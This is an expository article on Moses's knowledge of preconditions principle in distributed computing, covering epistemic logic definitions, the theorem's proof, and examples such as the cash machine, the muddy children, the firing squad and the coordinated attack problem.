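# The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle: Why an Agent Must Know a Condition That Its Action Requires

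## What it means for an agent in a system to know something

The knowledge of preconditions principle is the theorem that if a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must know that the condition holds whenever it performs that action. An agent can be a person, a robot, a program or one machine in a network. The principle comes from distributed computing, the study of separate machines that work on a common task and exchange messages over a network. The computer scientist Yoram Moses formulated and proved the principle in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016).

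A machine that sends a file in small packets must keep its copy of each packet until the packet reaches the other side, because it may have to send it again. This requirement concerns where the packet is, not what the sender knows. But the sender cannot see whether the packet has arrived, so a safe design makes it wait for an acknowledgement before discarding its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, pointed out that designers usually explain such rules in terms of knowledge, saying that the sender "knows" the packet got through once the acknowledgement arrives. The designers' formal proofs did not mention knowledge, and their combinatorial arguments were hard to follow and obscured this reasoning.

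Turning this habit of speech into a theorem requires an exact definition of "know". Roughly, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. An exact definition must also specify which situations are possible and when an agent can tell two of them apart.

### States, runs and points

A global state describes the whole system at one instant. It consists of a local state for each agent and an environment state, which covers whatever the local states leave out, such as messages in transit or broken links.

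The person building the model decides what goes into a local state. Moses's rule of thumb is to include the information that the agent may use when choosing what to do. That could be the current contents of a simple machine's memory, or the full sequence of events observed so far by an agent that forgets nothing. Halpern and Moses favour the full sequence for impossibility proofs, because an agent that cannot act correctly using everything it has observed cannot do so using less.

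A run is one complete possible history, represented by a function r that assigns a global state r(t) to each time t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Agent i's local state at time t in that run is r_i(t). A system R is a set of runs, usually all the runs of some protocol in some environment. A protocol is the rule that gives each agent's action, or permitted actions, for each local state. Assumptions about the environment need no separate statement because they determine which runs R contains. For example, if every message arrives within one step in all the runs of R, then R is a system with fast, reliable delivery.

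A point (r,t) consists of a run r and a time t in that run. Facts are true or false at points, because the same fact can be false early in a run and true later.

In the standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) give a simple example in which a sender has to get a single bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages. The sender transmits the bit at every step until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver starts sending acknowledgements once it has the bit, and never stops. The sender's local state records the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived, so it has four possible values. The receiver's local state has three possible values, which are empty, 0 and 1. The environment's state records who sent what at each step. The system consists of every run that starts with the environment's record and the receiver both empty,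 and in which each message either arrives or is lost. There are infinitely many runs, because the bit may arrive at any step or never arrive.

### When an agent knows a fact

Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent has the same local state at both. Agent i knows a fact φ at a point if φ is true at every point of the system that i cannot distinguish from it. In symbols, with K_i φ for "agent i knows φ" and ⊨ for "the fact on the right is true at the point on the left":

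(R, r, t) ⊨ K_i φ if and only if (R, r', t') ⊨ φ for every point (r', t') of R such that r'_i(t') = r_i(t).

In the toy system, the sender's bit is 0 at every point where the receiver's local state is 0, so a receiver in that state knows the bit. While the receiver's state is empty, the bit is 0 at some of the points it cannot tell apart and 1 at others, so it does not know the bit. Once the sender's local state carries the acknowledgement mark, the receiver has the bit at every point compatible with that state, so the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. Before then the sender does not know this, even in a run where the first message got through. Fagin and colleagues observe that if the sender stops transmitting before it knows this, the receiver may never get the bit.

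In this model, an agent considers φ possible exactly when it does not know that φ is false. Two situations are indistinguishable to an agent if it cannot tell from its information which one is actual, even if it understands how they differ. For example, someone in San Francisco with no news from London understands that a sunny London differs from a rainy one, but cannot tell whether London is sunny or rainy.

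The definition does not require t' to equal t, so an agent without a clock may be unable to tell an early point from a late one. Many analyses include the current time in every local state, so only points at the same time need to be compared. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) uses this form of the definition to work out what agents learn when no message arrives.

### Why known facts are true, and the other S5 properties

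For a given agent, having the same local state is an equivalence relation between points. Every point has the same local state as itself (reflexivity). If one point has the same local state as another, the reverse is also true (symmetry). If a first point has the same local state as a second, and the second has the same local state as a third, then so do the first and third (transitivity). The relation therefore divides the points of the system into separate cells, one for each of the agent's local states. The agent knows φ at a point exactly when φ is true at every point in that point's cell.

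Logicians call the resulting properties of knowledge the S5 properties, after the axiom system S5. The textbook's second chapter, *A Model for Knowledge*, states and proves five of them. The proofs are short if one thinks in terms of cells.

- The knowledge axiom, K_i φ ⇒ φ: whatever an agent knows is true. The actual point lies in its own cell, so a fact that is true throughout the cell is true at the actual point.
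- The distribution axiom, (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ K_i ψ: an agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. If φ and the implication are both true throughout the cell, so is ψ.
- Positive introspection, K_i φ ⇒ K_i K_i φ: an agent that knows a fact knows that it knows it. All points in a cell have the same cell, so an agent that knows φ at one of them knows φ at all of them.
- Negative introspection, ¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬K_i φ: an agent that does not know a fact knows that it does not. A single point in the cell where φ is false is enough to spoil knowledge of φ at every other point there.
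- The knowledge generalization rule: if φ is true at every point of the system, then every agent knows φ at every point. This is much weaker than φ ⇒ K_i φ, which would give an agent knowledge of every truth.

Philosophers have traditionally used the knowledge axiom to separate knowledge from belief, since a person can believe something false but cannot know it. Introspection is more doubtful for people, who often fail to notice what they do not know. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, acknowledges that philosophers have good arguments against some of these properties, but argues that different applications call for different notions of knowledge. For machines in a network, an agent's local state determines what the agent knows, and therefore also whether it knows it, so the introspection axioms involve no claim about psychology.

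### The same run in two systems

In an example from Moses, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1, and it reaches him one step later. Whether Alice knows at time 2 that the message has arrived depends on the set R.

Suppose first that R is a system in which messages may be lost or take longer than one round. Then R contains another run in which Alice has the same local state at time 2 but the message has not arrived. She cannot distinguish that point from the actual one, so she does not know that the message has arrived. Now suppose the same run belongs to a system R' in which every message takes exactly one round. Bob has the message at every point of R' where Alice has that local state, so she knows that it has arrived, although nobody has told her. Her local state and the actual events are the same in both cases, and only the other possible runs differ.

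Moses's other example is a bedside lamp with a switch on its cable. When the switch is OFF, it "knows" that the lamp is dark, because the lamp is dark at every point at which the switch is off. Whether the switch knows that the lamp is shining when it is ON depends on the system R. If R contains a run in which the bulb has burnt out, then the lamp is dark at some points where the switch is on, and the switch does not know that the lamp is shining. If the bulb, cord, plug and switch work in every run of R, then the switch does know it. The switch's knowledge in the OFF position also depends on R, because it would not know that the lamp is dark if R contained a run in which a faulty switch failed to cut the current.

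What an agent knows therefore depends on the set of runs in the system. If a fact does not itself concern anyone's knowledge, adding runs can take away an agent's knowledge of it at a given point but can never create that knowledge. A new run may contain a point that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one and at which the fact is false, while all the old indistinguishable points remain. Conversely, a designer can give machines knowledge they would otherwise lack by choosing a protocol that rules out certain runs, such as one that requires a machine to report trouble at once.

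The knowledge axiom is also limited, because it guarantees the truth of known facts only at the points of R, not in histories that the modeller left out. The person in San Francisco knows that the sun is shining there only because the model, as *A Model for Knowledge* notes, contains no world in which that person is hallucinating. If bulbs do burn out but R has no run in which one does, then in the model the switch knows something that may be false in reality. Any claim that an agent knows a condition therefore depends on which possibilities the model includes.

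### Knowledge without awareness or computation

Under this definition, even a light switch can know something, because an outside observer, typically the designer or analyst of the system, ascribes knowledge to the agent. The agent need not represent the fact, be able to answer questions about it, or have any inner life. Halpern and Moses consider the extreme case of agents whose information is the same at every point. These agents cannot distinguish any point from another, but they still know every fact that is true throughout the system.

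Engineers already talk about knowledge this way. Fagin and colleagues point out that when someone analysing a protocol says that process 2 does not know that process 3 is faulty, the remark is often meant as a claim about indistinguishable points. By the definition above, it is true exactly when process 3 is not faulty at some point that process 2 cannot tell apart from the actual one. Moses makes a similar case for ten-line programs. Their designers need to ask whether such a program has enough information to act correctly, and the definition makes that question precise without assuming that the program has thoughts.

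The definition also ignores how much computation an agent needs to work something out. Suppose an agent reads a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two primes. The number is part of the agent's local state, so the number and its prime factors are the same at every point the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. The definition therefore implies that the agent knows the factors as soon as it reads the number, even if it has no practical way of finding them. More generally, agents know all the logical consequences of what they know, a property usually called logical omniscience. It follows from the distribution axiom and the generalization rule, which hold in every model built on possible worlds, whichever worlds an agent considers possible.

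This notion of knowledge is wrong for some purposes. *Introduction and Overview* stresses that an agent which has to act on its knowledge must be able to compute it, so externally ascribed knowledge is not enough. But for a result about what action requires, it is useful that the notion demands so little. An agent that lacks knowledge even in this weak sense doesn't have enough information to determine whether the condition holds, and a faster processor or a cleverer program working from the same information would not change that. An agent that does have the knowledge has the information it needs, though it may still be unable to extract the answer in time.

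### Stable facts and local facts

Stable facts come up repeatedly in proofs about knowledge and action. A fact is stable in a system if, once true in a run, it stays true for the rest of that run. For example, "Bob has received the message" is stable, but "the message is in transit" is not. Moses writes does_i(α) for the fact that agent i is performing action α now, and did_i(α) for the fact that i is performing it now or has performed it before. did_i(α) is always stable, but does_i(α) generally is not, since an agent can perform α at one moment and do something else at the next.

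A fact φ is local to agent i, or i-local, if i knows it whenever it is true. In symbols, φ ⇒ K_i φ holds at every point of R. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) expresses the same idea through local states. An event is local to an agent if it holds exactly when the agent's local state belongs to some fixed set. Receiving a message is normally local to the receiver, and the value of a variable in a program's own memory is local to that program. In the toy system, the value of the bit and the arrival of an acknowledgement are local to the sender, while the arrival of the bit is local to the receiver. A fact can be local to two agents if each agent's local state determines whether it is true.

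By positive introspection, every fact of the form K_i φ is local to i, whatever φ is about. An agent's action can depend only on facts local to it. A protocol can therefore require Alice to act when she knows that Bob has the message, but it cannot require her to act when he has it unless that fact is local to her.

An agent can stop knowing a fact that remains true. If its local state contains only the present contents of its memory, it can overwrite its evidence of a past event and reach a state that it could also have reached if the event had not happened. It then no longer knows that the event happened. An agent whose local state is its complete history never loses knowledge in this way. It can still stop knowing a temporary fact, such as the reading of a clock, because the fact stops being true, but it will later know that it once knew it.

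### Where the definition came from

The idea of a formal logic of knowledge goes back at least to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book on the subject, and the possible-worlds approach behind the definition above is close to his. Through the 1960s, philosophers mostly debated which axioms were right and tended to consider a single knower. Interest in groups of knowers came from several sources, including the philosopher David Lewis's work on conventions in 1969 and the economist Robert Aumann's work on agreement in 1976.

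Halpern and Moses brought the approach to distributed computing in a 1984 conference paper, which they revised for a journal in 1990. In their version, the possible worlds are the points of a system and the knowers are its processors. They credit Cynthia Dwork and Stan Rosenschein with independently suggesting particular forms of the definition to them. Their main interest was common knowledge, in which everyone in a group knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lehmann also applied the concept of knowledge to systems of several agents in 1984, and variants of Halpern and Moses's framework followed within two years from Parikh and Ramanujam and from Chandy and Misra.

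Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi collected this work in *Reasoning About Knowledge* in 1995, using the global states, runs and systems that have since become standard. Moses used the book's framework to formulate the principle in 2015, according to his lecture slides, *Knowledge and Distributed Coordination* (Moses, 2019). To prove it, he had to add one assumption, that an agent's local state determines whether it acts.

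## The theorem that a required condition must be known

### Printing the maximum

Moses introduces the principle with a task he calls Computing the Max. Four agents form a line, and each exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Each agent starts with a natural number: agent 1 has 75, agent 2 has 100, agent 3 has 80 and agent 4 has 90. Agent 1 must print the largest of these numbers and nothing else.

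Suppose agent 2 sends agent 1 the message "v2 = 100", meaning that agent 2's own number is 100. Agent 1 now has the right answer in its memory, and printing 100 would meet the specification. In a second run, the only difference is that agent 3 has 150, so 100 is the wrong answer. If agent 1 can receive the same message there, it has the same local state in both runs. Agent 1 chooses what to do from its local state alone, so it prints 100 in both runs or in neither. It therefore has to wait, even in the run where 100 is correct.

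Whether the second run can occur depends on the protocol. Moses describes one in which numbers travel from agent 4 towards agent 1, and each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received. Agent 4 sends 90. Agent 3 holds 80, so it sends 90, and agent 2 holds 100, so it sends 100. If agent 3 had started with 150, agent 2 would have sent 150. Under this protocol, 100 is the maximum in every run in which agent 1 holds 75 and receives 100, so agent 1 can print it at once, even though it has seen only one number besides its own.

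Collecting all the numbers may not be enough either. Suppose agent 1 has received 100, 80 and 90, but nothing in its local state rules out a fifth agent beyond agent 4. Moses's lecture slides show a possible run in which a fifth agent holds 200. Agent 1 has seen every number in the actual network, but it cannot print the maximum until it has evidence that the network ends at agent 4. But if no agent can start with a number above 100, agent 1 knows the maximum as soon as it learns that some agent has 100, however many agents there are.

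Agent 1 can also learn the answer from messages that do not arrive. In Moses's timed version of the task, all agents start at time 0, and a message takes one clock cycle to arrive and take effect. An agent forwards a number towards agent 1 only if the number is larger than any it has sent before. Agent 1 has a clock and knows that the network's diameter, the greatest distance between any two agents, is 3.

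At time 1 agent 1 receives 100 from agent 2. It does not yet know the maximum, because a larger number starting at agent 3 would reach it only at time 2, and one starting at agent 4 only at time 3. In the actual run, agent 2 does not forward the 80 or the 90, because it has already sent 100. Agent 1 receives no more messages, and at time 3 it knows that the maximum is 100, because in every run with a larger number another message would have reached it by then.

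The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described this kind of silence as sending a "null message", and *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* explains that it carries information only if the receiver considered a real message possible. If a process never sends anything at a given moment, its silence then is uninformative. Possible crashes also weaken the inference. If agent 2 might have stopped working after sending 100, agent 1 can conclude from silence only that agent 2 has crashed or that no larger number has reached it, so agent 1 can't print at time 3.

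These solutions differ in which messages the agents send, how many numbers agent 1 sees and how long it waits. In all of them, agent 1 prints a number c only when it knows that the maximum is c. *Knowledge and Action in DA and BDA* (Moses, 2018) describes this as the single property that unifies all solutions to the task.

### Necessary conditions and conscious actions

To generalise from this example, Moses needs two definitions. A fact ψ is a necessary condition for agent i's performing α in a system R if ψ is true at every point of R at which i performs α. In symbols, for every point (r,t) of R:

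if (R, r, t) ⊨ does_i(α), then (R, r, t) ⊨ ψ.

Necessary conditions usually come from a specification. If R contains the runs of a correct protocol for the maximum task, then "the maximum is 100" is a necessary condition for printing 100, since a protocol that printed 100 when the maximum was different would be incorrect. In the system generated by an incorrect protocol, the same fact may not be a necessary condition. The definition also covers regularities that the specification doesn't require. If agent 1 happens never to print before time 3, then "the time is at least 3" is a necessary condition for its printing.

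An action α is a conscious action for agent i in R if i's local state completely determines whether i performs it. That is, for all points (r,t) and (r',t') of R:

if r_i(t) = r'_i(t'), then (R, r, t) ⊨ does_i(α) if and only if (R, r', t') ⊨ does_i(α).

Moses's later slides use the plainer term "deterministic action" for a conscious action, which has nothing to do with awareness. He gives a simple case in which all of an agent's actions are conscious. The agent follows a deterministic protocol, so its local state determines what it does when it moves, and it gets to move at every time step. An action that depends on a coin toss or an outside scheduler is generally not conscious, and the theorem can fail for it.

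This restriction limits how widely the theorem applies. Moses calls the theorem model independent because it does not depend on the network's layout, on timing assumptions, or on whether agents communicate by messages or through shared memory. But in a footnote to the same paper, Moses excludes asynchronous systems, in which agents may wait an unpredictable time for their turn to move. An agent in such a system can have the same local state at two points but get to act at only one of them. Moses notes that variants of the theorem cover these systems.

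By definition, an agent performing a conscious action also performs it at every point that the agent can't distinguish from the present one, so the agent knows that it is performing the action. In other words, does_i(α) is local to i. Moses does not have to assume that agents observe their own actions. In his model the environment's state records who did what, and an agent may have no access to that record.

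### The theorem and its proof

Moses's Theorem 3.1 is the formal version of the principle:

Let α be a conscious action for i in R. If ψ is a necessary condition for does_i(α) in R, then K_i ψ is also a necessary condition for does_i(α) in R.

The proof follows the definitions closely.

1. Take any point (r,t) of R at which i performs α. We have to show that i knows ψ there.
2. Take any point (r',t') of R that i cannot distinguish from (r,t). By definition, i has the same local state at both.
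3. Since α is a conscious action, i performs α at (r',t') as well. This step uses the first premise.
4. Since ψ is a necessary condition for α, ψ is true at (r',t'). This step uses the second premise.
5. The point (r',t') was an arbitrary choice among the points that i cannot distinguish from (r,t), so ψ is true at all of them. By the definition of knowledge, i knows ψ at (r,t).
6. The point (r,t) was an arbitrary choice among the points at which i performs α. So i knows ψ at every such point, which makes K_i ψ a necessary condition for α.

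In the paper, Moses proves the contrapositive. Suppose that i performs α at some point without knowing ψ. Then ψ is false at some other point that i cannot distinguish from the first. Since α is conscious, i also performs α at this second point, where ψ is false, so ψ is not a necessary condition for α.

An agent that acts without knowing the required condition may still act correctly. If agent 1 prints 100 immediately after receiving "v2 = 100", and the maximum happens to be 100, its output is correct. But the protocol is faulty, because it has another run where agent 1 prints 100 and the maximum is 150. A single act without the required knowledge therefore proves that the protocol violates its specification in some run, even if every observed run was correct.

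A designer can show that an action would violate the specification by finding one indistinguishable point at which the condition is false, but showing that the action is safe requires establishing the condition at every indistinguishable point. Moses therefore describes indistinguishability and knowledge as duals in the abstract of a 2018 University of Edinburgh talk, *Indistinguishability, Duality, and Coordination*, saying that indistinguishability determines when a specification rules out an action and knowledge determines when it permits one.

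The theorem needs the premise that α is conscious. The condition "i is performing α" is necessary for α, because it is true whenever i performs α. If the theorem held for this condition without the premise, i would know that it was performing α whenever it did so, which is what it means for α to be conscious. So if α is not conscious, the theorem fails for this condition, although it may still hold for others.

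### The cash machine, the judge and the jellyfish

Moses's best-known illustration is a cash machine. The bank allows the machine to pay out only to customers with a large enough balance. Alice has plenty of money and asks for a modest sum, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it declines the withdrawal.

The machine is working correctly when it refuses Alice, even though paying her would break no rule. Its local state contains only her card, her request and the fact that the bank has not answered. The machine has exactly the same local state in another possible run, where the customer's account is empty. If its program pays out in this state, it also pays out in that run and breaks the bank's rule. A program that always obeys the rule therefore has to refuse both customers.

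The theorem gives the same result. Good credit is a necessary condition for paying, so the machine's knowledge that the customer has good credit is also a necessary condition. When the connection is down, the machine does not know this.

A bank that wants Alice to get her money can change either the rule or the set of possible runs. It could change the rule, for instance, by accepting some risk on small withdrawals, so that good credit is no longer a necessary condition for those payments. It could change the possible runs by setting aside part of Alice's balance for withdrawals at this one machine and having the machine record how much is left. The machine's local state would then guarantee that the money was there. A stored copy of yesterday's balance would not guarantee this, because Alice could have emptied her account elsewhere since then.

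Moses argues that the principle applies well beyond computers. If a legal system may jail people only for crimes they committed, then the judge or jury must know that the defendant committed the crime. This is a severe demand in the technical sense of "know". If the evidence is compatible with innocence in even one possible case, a court that convicts on it will jail an innocent person in that case, even if all its verdicts so far have been correct.

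His biological example is a jellyfish that never stings its own flesh. The cell that fires the sting must know, in the same sense, that its target is not part of the jellyfish, which suggests that the animal has some mechanism for telling its own flesh from other targets. A biologist can therefore use the theorem to guide research, by looking for the information on which the cell's behaviour depends. But if the jellyfish stings itself even once in a thousand times, the theorem implies nothing about what the cell knows.

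The condition can also concern the future. One of Moses's examples is a gambler, Don, who bets on the racehorse Phar Lap only if Phar Lap will win. If this holds in every possible run, and Don's local state determines whether he bets, then whenever he bets on the horse, he knows it will win. Most people would conclude that no ordinary gambler bets this way. The theorem also implies that when an agent cannot know a condition, no protocol can both let it act and guarantee that condition.

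### What the theorem does not claim

The theorem sets a minimum for correct action, and it is easy to read more into it.

By the theorem, an agent must know any condition that its action requires, but knowing it may not be enough to make acting correct. It is enough in the maximum task, because the specification places only one restriction on printing and whatever an agent knows is true. Most actions have several necessary conditions. A cash machine that knows Alice's balance may still have to check her PIN and her daily limit, and it must know that each of these requirements holds too. Moses also mentions a variant of the maximum task in which agent 4 must print a number as well, but not before agent 1 does, so agent 4 might know the maximum early and still have to wait.

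The theorem also does not imply that an agent should act once it knows the condition. A cash machine that never pays anyone satisfies the bank's credit rule, and an agent 1 that never prints satisfies the rule against printing a wrong number. If the designer wants the agent to act, the specification must require that separately.

*Null Messages, Information and Coordination* describes a task that combines the two kinds of requirement. A source process starts with a bit, 0 or 1, and another process j has a variable that it can write only once. Process j must never set the variable to 1 if the bit is 0, and it must eventually set the variable to 1 in the "nice" run, where the bit is 1 and no process crashes. By the theorem, the first requirement means that j must know that the bit is 1 before it sets the variable to 1. The second means that j must gain this knowledge in the nice run. Once j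 knows that the bit is 1, it can safely set the variable to 1, because known facts are true. The task is therefore equivalent to ensuring that j eventually learns in the nice run that the bit is 1.

The theorem does not require an inner representation, since knowledge in this sense does not need one. Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, explains why ordinary programs can seem to violate the principle. An agent's local state determines what it knows, so a rule that triggers an action only in suitable local states is already a test for knowledge. Programmers write these rules in terms of local states, which gives the false impression that knowledge plays no part.

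An engineer describes the same puzzle in a post on the blog emptysqua.re. The engineer constantly thinks about what processes know when analysing an algorithm such as Raft, in which a leader directs several machines that keep copies of a log. Once a majority of the machines have confirmed that they hold a new entry, the leader knows that the entry is durable and can report success to the user. Yet the engineer calls this talk of knowledge anthropomorphism, and specifies algorithms in TLA+, a language that has no notion of knowledge and only describes which steps follow from which states. Under the definition used here, the leader does know that the entry is durable, provided that a majority of confirmations guarantees it in every run.

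Finally, the theorem applies even when the specification does not mention knowledge. The bank's rule mentions only Alice's account, not the machine's information. The machine must know her balance because it has to follow that rule and can act only on its local state. This requirement holds for every correct machine, even if the engineer who builds it has never heard of a logic of knowledge.

### Is the theorem trivial?

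The proof has six steps and uses each premise once, so a reader might object that the theorem has no real content. Moses himself called it "a simple principle" in the abstract of a 2013 lecture at Princeton University, two years before he published the proof, and in the paper he describes the statement as "deceptively simple".

The S5 properties of knowledge make the proof even shorter. If ψ is a necessary condition for α, then does_i(α) ⇒ ψ is true at every point of the system, so by the generalization rule agent i always knows this implication. If α is a conscious action, then i knows does_i(α) whenever it performs α. By the distribution axiom, i then also knows ψ.

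van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Unbelievably Complex*, reduce the principle to a single rule of inference. Their logic describes what agents believe, and it includes formulas that depend only on one agent's own perspective. If φ_a is such a formula for agent a, the rule is:

from φ_a → ψ, infer φ_a → □_a ψ,

where □_a ψ means that a believes ψ. In a footnote they suggest reading φ_a as "a is performing α", which turns the rule into Moses's principle. Beliefs in their logic can be false, so the derivation doesn't depend on the axiom that known facts are true. What it does depend on is that a formula about a's own perspective is true exactly when a believes it. Applied to actions, this is the assumption that the agent's local state settles whether it acts.

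More precisely, the objection is that the theorem follows directly from the definitions. If an agent's action depends only on its information, the agent can act only when that information guarantees every condition that always holds when it acts. The theorem is therefore logically trivial.

Moses replies that the theorem helps designers see a requirement that their specifications leave unstated. Specifications usually consist of simple conditions on actions, such as a rule about balances or the largest number. By the theorem, the agent must also know that each such condition holds when it acts. The designer must therefore ensure that the protocol gets the necessary information to the agent and that the agent detects that it has this information. Moses observes that engineers do not normally set out their problems or solutions in this way.

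One of the two jobs can be done without the other. In the timed version of the maximum task, agent 1 knows at time 3 that the maximum is 100. If its program reacts only to incoming messages and never checks the clock, the agent will fail to print, even though its local state contains everything it needs. Delivering more messages would not repair this program, because it lacks a test for the local states in which it should print. That test can also be hard to compute.

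The maximum task also shows why designers should state the hidden requirement that agent 1 know the maximum before printing it. Asking when agent 1 knows the maximum gives the right time to print, both when each agent passes on the larger number and when the network might contain a fifth agent. The more obvious rule, that agent 1 must collect all the numbers, would make it wait unnecessarily in the first case and let it print too early in the second.

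The reply is convincing about the theorem's usefulness, but it also shows that the hard part is finding out when the agent comes to know the required fact. The theorem identifies that fact but does not help the designer find out when the agent knows it, which depends on the protocol, the network, the timing of messages and the possible failures. Moses accepts that intuition is good enough in simple cases, and that such cases would not justify building a whole theory of knowledge. He thinks the theory becomes worthwhile when the necessary condition is itself about other agents. If one agent may act only when another has acted, and the other agent's action has necessary conditions of its own, then the first agent must know something about what the second one knew. Reasoning of this kind led to an unusually fast protocol for reaching agreement among machines that may crash.

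## Acting at the same moment requires common knowledge

Suppose Ann and Ben have to carry a piano down a staircase. Ann may lift her end only if the stairs are clear, and neither may lift unless the other lifts at the same moment. By the basic theorem, Ann must know that the stairs are clear and that Ben is lifting when she lifts. Ben must likewise know that Ann is lifting, and therefore that the stairs are clear, so Ann must know that he knows this. Moses proved that these requirements continue without end, so Ann and Ben need common knowledge that the stairs are clear.

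### What common knowledge adds

Everyone in a group can know a fact without the fact being common knowledge. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with an old puzzle. Two children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and the children all answer truthfully at the same time.

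Every child already knows what the father announces, because every child can see mud. But each muddy child thinks their own forehead might be clean, in which case the other muddy child would see no mud. So neither muddy child knows that the other knows someone is muddy until the father announces it. Both answer "no" to the first question. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered "yes", so both answer "yes" to the second question. Without the announcement, they would answer "no" every time.

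If k children are muddy, they need k levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows", which is always a finite number. Common knowledge includes every level. For a group G and a fact ψ, Moses writes C_G ψ for "ψ is common knowledge in G" and defines it as follows:

A fact ψ is common knowledge in a group G when everyone in G knows ψ, everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows ψ, and so on without end. Formally, (R, r, t) ⊨ C_G ψ if and only if (R, r, t) ⊨ K_i1 K_i2 ... K_im ψ for every m ≥ 1 and every sequence i1, i2, ..., im of agents in G.

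The same agent may appear more than once in a sequence, so the list for Ann and Ben includes "Ann knows that Ben knows that Ann knows ψ".

An equivalent definition avoids the infinite list. Two points of the system are linked whenever some agent in G cannot distinguish them, and ψ is common knowledge at a point exactly when ψ is true at every point that a finite chain of links can reach from there. Agents therefore don't have to work through the levels one at a time. If everyone in G knows a fact whenever it is true, then no chain of links leads from a point where it is true to one where it is false, so the fact is common knowledge whenever it is true.

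Linked points also agree on what is common knowledge, because the same points are reachable from both. So when ψ is common knowledge, every agent in G knows that it is. Halpern and Moses concluded that when a fact becomes common knowledge in a group, every member's local state must change at that same moment.

### The theorem for simultaneous actions

A set of actions, with one action α_i for each agent i in G, is necessarily simultaneous in R if, for all i and j in G, does_i(α_i) is a necessary condition for does_j(α_j). If two people happen to sneeze together in one run, but only one of them sneezes in another, their sneezes are not necessarily simultaneous.

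Ann's and Ben's lifts are necessarily simultaneous. Assume also that both are conscious actions, and let ψ be the fact that the stairs are clear.

1. ψ is a necessary condition for Ann's lifting. Ben lifts only when Ann does, so ψ is also a necessary condition for his lifting.
2. By the basic theorem, Ben knows ψ whenever he lifts.
3. Ann lifts only when Ben does, so "Ben knows ψ" is a necessary condition for her lifting. By the basic theorem, she knows that Ben knows ψ.
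4. Ben lifts only when Ann does, so he in turn must know that Ann knows that Ben knows ψ.

Simultaneity carries each condition over to the other person, and the basic theorem then puts another "knows" in front of it. The process can go on forever. Moses's Theorem 4.3 states the result for any group:

Suppose the actions α_i, for i in G, are necessarily simultaneous in R, and each is a conscious action for its agent. If ψ is a necessary condition for does_i(α_i) for some i in G, then C_G ψ is a necessary condition for does_j(α_j) for every j in G.

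The first step of the proof is that if a fact φ is a necessary condition for one agent's action, it is a necessary condition for every agent's action. This is because whenever agent j performs α_j, agent i performs α_i at the same point, and φ is true at every point where i performs α_i.

The rest of the proof is by induction on m, the number of "knows" operators in a chain. The claim is that for every sequence i1, ..., im of agents in G, K_i1 ... K_im ψ is a necessary condition for every agent's action.

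- **Base case, m = 0.** The chain is just ψ. It is a necessary condition for one agent's action by assumption, and so for every agent's action by the observation.
- **Inductive step.** Suppose the claim is true for chains of length m − 1, and take any sequence i1, i2, ..., im. The chain K_i2 ... K_im ψ has length m − 1, so it is a necessary condition for the action of agent i1 in particular. That action is conscious, so by the basic theorem K_i1 K_i2 ... K_im ψ is also a necessary condition for it. By the observation, this longer chain is a necessary condition for every agent's action.

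So whenever any agent in G acts, every finite chain is true, which is the definition of C_G ψ.

The inductive step needs both premises. If Ann sometimes lifts alone, even very rarely, then a condition that Ben's lifting requires may be false when she lifts. If her lifting is not a conscious action, the basic theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Firing together as early as possible

Moses applies the theorem to a simple version of the firing squad problem, in which no agent fails. Any agent may receive a "go" message from outside. All the agents must then fire at the same moment, and they may fire only if some agent has received a go message. "Firing" could mean updating every copy of a shared database at once, or making a public announcement at several sites simultaneously.

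Let ψ_go be the fact that some agent has received a go message, now or earlier. By the specification, ψ_go is a necessary condition for firing, and the firing actions are necessarily simultaneous. If these actions are also conscious, Theorem 4.3 implies that no agent can fire until C_G ψ_go is true.

For example, suppose there are two agents and every message takes exactly one time step. Only agent 1 can receive the go message directly, and it forwards the message to agent 2 at once. If agent 1 receives "go" at time 4, it knows ψ_go then, but agent 2 does not. Agent 2 receives the message at time 5. Agent 1 knows this because the delay is fixed, agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows it, and so on through every level. So ψ_go becomes common knowledge at time 5, and both agents can fire.

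In Moses's general solution, every agent fires when C_G ψ_go first becomes true. This is correct because some agent has received a go message, since whatever is common knowledge is true, and the agents fire together, since they all come to know C_G ψ_go at the same moment. By Theorem 4.3, they could not have fired any earlier.

"Earlier" is relative to a given exchange of messages. If agent 1 waited three steps before passing the message on, common knowledge would arise three steps later, and firing then would still be the best the agents could do with those messages. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that common knowledge will arise. In some systems it can't, so the agents can never fire.

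### Two generals who can never attack

The best-known case of this kind is the coordinated attack problem, also called the two generals' problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack simultaneously, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured. On this night, the messenger gets through every time. How long do the generals need to arrange an attack?

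The two generals can never coordinate their attack. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and general B receives it. But A doesn't know that it arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A cannot attack yet. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now A knows that B has the order, but B doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, and attacking together requires all of the infinitely many levels.

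Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975 as a story about two groups of gangsters, and Jim Gray introduced the generals in 1978. Halpern and Moses treat the impossibility as something of a folk theorem among designers of operating systems. They traced it to common knowledge and proved a more general result. They assume that each general follows a deterministic protocol, that neither attacks if no messages get through, and that a general who has stopped receiving messages can't rule out that the other has stopped receiving them too.

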